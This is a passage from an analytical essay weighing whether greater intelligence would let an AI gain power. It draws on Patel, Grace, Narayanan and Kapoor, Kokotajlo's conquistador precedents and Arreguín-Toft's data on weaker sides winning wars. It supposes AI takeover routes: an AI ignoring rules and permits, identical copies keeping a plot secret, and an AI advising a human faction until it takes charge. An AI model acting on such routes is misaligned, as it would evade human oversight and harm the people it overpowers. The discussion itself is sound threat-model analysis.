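But the team could use the waiting time to plan better experiments. If it needed only 4 rounds instead of 20, it would finish in about a month, and it could run several tests at once if it had enough laboratories. So thinking faster helps little here unless it leads to more informative experiments, which could help a lot. How much is hard to say, because it depends on how many of the original 20 rounds were necessary.

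The evidence from 2026 partly fits Sosin's view. Smith observes that AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, while American employment had hardly changed and productivity was growing well but not exceptionally. Mathematicians could check the answer without building anything. But the writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith also quotes, blames governance and other "frictions" for the slow economic effect. If Teslo is right, that slow effect is weak evidence about the limits of intelligence, and an AI that ignored rules and permits might move faster than one that obeyed them.

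Some knowledge is also hard to obtain because nobody has written it down. Smith's example is the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chip-making machines. They are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Zeiss's method consists of many small techniques spread among its employees, who don't always notice that they are using them. So neither a spy copying documents nor an AI reading the internet could learn it.

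Smith thinks AI could eventually learn such methods by recording what workers do, through smart glasses, gloves and sensors around the factory, and then suggesting small changes to test. The factory's owner would still have to let it install the sensors. AI might also find what he calls "cloud laws", patterns that are real but too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. Language may be one, since AI learned to use it fluently after researchers had failed for decades to reduce it to simple rules. If there are many such patterns, an AI could learn much more from existing data than people have.

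The need for experiments limits some attacks much more than others. An AI designing a new germ or machine would probably have to test it in the physical world, whereas one looking for a flaw in PHP would need only a copy of the software.

### Intelligence and authority

An agent that knows exactly what to do may still lack the standing to do it. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence to someone as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

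If intelligence means only skill with abstract ideas, then the most intelligent people are not the most powerful. As Patel says, "The physicists are not running the world." Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning. In the real world, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. A president can give orders because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate.

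Defining capability to exclude resources and authority avoids the problem with Stalin, whose army and police count as resources. Another problem remains, because Stalin was a cobbler's son who began with neither resources nor authority. Acquiring authority takes skill, and nothing in Patel's argument rules out a machine having that skill. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. His doubt is about current training, which makes AI systems better at tasks such as coding but may do little for their ability to gain power.

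Grace argues that power comes from society rather than the individual mind. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes this to knowledge that other people accumulated and to the banks and communications that let him use it. Being twice as clever as Bob would help someone buy a larger share of the technology everyone else uses, but it would not give them technology twice as good.

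The same reasoning applies to inventing weapons. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that anyone who expects a somewhat superhuman AI to outdo such a project alone is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

An AI's power may depend heavily on its position in society. If it cannot own property, vote or collect wages, its owners receive the profits from its work, and it may gain little power however good that work is. Grace adds that the rewards for intelligence among people are modest. By one estimate, somebody with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than somebody of average IQ. But the estimate compares people who all have human rights and human brains, so it is weak evidence about an agent with neither.

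Computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor build their view of AI around limits of this kind. Their original essay, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), divides intelligence into capability and power. Their guide to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) explains that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so they have many chances to intervene between a laboratory advance and its effects. Many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although better technology has existed for decades.

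Narayanan and Kapoor also think people are already close to the limit in some tasks. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to make people nearly perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant unaided brains, because human ability includes training and tools. The contest in which AI changed more minds than elite debaters doesn't settle whether they are right about persuasion, since nobody in it was asked to act against their own interests.

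External limits can fail, however, if people remove them. A company does this when it gives an AI control of its accounts and email, perhaps for good commercial reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI "are (and should be)" external. The "should be" is a recommendation, and it protects only those who follow it.

### Many copies

Patel's own historical example suggests a reply to his argument. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. But Britain had many people like him, who helped it build an empire. Patel infers that intelligence benefits groups more than individuals. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, without any single AI outthinking the world.

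A reader of Patel's essay replied that an AI could be a group, because its owners can run thousands of nearly identical copies. Each copy might combine a physicist's grasp of ideas with a politician's grasp of people. If a hundred thousand copies work on the project, they cancel out Grace's factor of a hundred thousand. Grace accepts that the outcome probably depends on the total amount of AI labour. AI systems could probably take over the world if together they were as capable as a million human civilisations, but probably not if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann.

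Copies of an agent would have an unusual advantage in keeping secrets. If each of 100 human conspirators has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of staying secret. Identical copies in similar situations would tend to make the same choice, so if one is loyal to the plan, the others probably are too.

The similarity between copies of an agent would hurt their collective judgement. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If 101 copies with the same 60 per cent chance always give the same answer, their majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time. A group of copies could therefore do a great deal of work and still fail because of one mistaken assumption. Giving them different information or instructions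 would make their errors more independent, but might make their loyalty less certain.

Copies of an AI also need computers, electricity and some way to communicate, and people may control all three. Grace points out that corporations already pursue goals with abilities far beyond any individual's, yet people mostly keep them in check. But a corporation's employees can refuse an order or call a journalist, and a group of AI copies might have no member willing to do either.

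### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups have sometimes gained control without starting with much authority. *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, then defeated a larger Spanish expedition that had come to arrest him and added its survivors to his own force. The Aztecs drove him out of the city with heavy losses in 1520, but he captured it the following year.

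Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire. He seized and killed the emperor, but Manco Inca, whom he had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Spain did not gain complete control until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513 he took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from states that had gunpowder and sometimes more cannons than he did.

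Kokotajlo credits technology and strategic and diplomatic skill for the conquistadors' victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. He also thinks the skill came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for over a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

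Readers objected that disease explains much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox spread through Mexico before the final siege, and an epidemic had struck the Incas before Pizarro met their emperor. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories.

Kokotajlo also denies choosing only the successes, on the grounds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier led a force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. The Aztec and Inca conquests support only Kokotajlo's cautious claim that small forces *occasionally* conquer large regions.

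### When the weaker side wins

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft gives a more systematic count in his book *How the Weak Win Wars*. He measures each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and includes wars in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other. A country therefore qualifies as the stronger side if it has a little over three times as many people and soldiers as its enemy.

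| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 16 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 15 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 22 | 51.2% |

From 1800 to 2003, the weaker side won 57 of 200 wars, or 28.5 per cent. The majority in the last row depends on a single war. The 200 wars include those in Afghanistan and Iraq that began in the early 2000s, and the figures add up only if Arreguín-Toft counted both as victories for the stronger side. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021, so the number of wars won by the weaker side depends partly on when one stops counting.

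In an earlier article with the same title, Arreguín-Toft (2001) explains these results by strategy. If both sides attack each other's armies, the stronger one wins quickly. If the weaker side avoids battle and wears down its opponent's will, as guerrillas do, the war drags on and the stronger side may give up. The political scientist Andrew Mack argues instead that powerful countries lose because they have less at stake. On this view, North Vietnam was fighting for survival, while the United States could leave without risking its own. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong countries often persuade themselves that a distant war is vital. He adds that Mack's theory does not explain why weak sides have won more often over time.

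This record gives people only limited reassurance. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and a population that supports them, and Arreguín-Toft warns that their strategy brings extreme losses against an enemy that shows no restraint or wants to destroy their people. A superintelligence also might not have voters who tire of the war or a home to withdraw to.

An AI that was still short of resources could also be the weaker side, as Cortés was when he landed. The count of wars and the story of the conquistadors both show that numbers alone do not decide a conflict. Neither isolates the effect of intelligence, because the winners differed from the losers in many other ways.

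| Winner | Technology | Disease | Allies | Experience or will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | Steel, horses and guns | Smallpox during the war | At least 80,000 local warriors | Earlier Spanish conquests |
| Pizarro | Steel, horses and guns | Epidemic before the meeting with the emperor | Some Inca generals | Cortés's example |
| Afonso | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannons | No part in the success | Local enemies of his opponents | A century of Portuguese forts in Africa |
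| North Vietnam | Worse than its opponent's | No part in the success | The Soviet Union and China | More at stake than the United States |

Nobody has good reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might help an AI as experience helped the conquistadors. That is possible, but the best evidence that skill can overcome numbers comes from chess engines playing at odds, and those engines also had enormous amounts of practice.

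The conquests weaken Patel's argument in one respect, because they show that an outsider can borrow authority. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The allies joined him because they resented Aztec rule, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with them. Kokotajlo imagines an AI similarly advising one human faction in a conflict with another until the AI is in charge. It would have to find people with a grievance or an ambition, and convince them that it would keep its promises after they had won.
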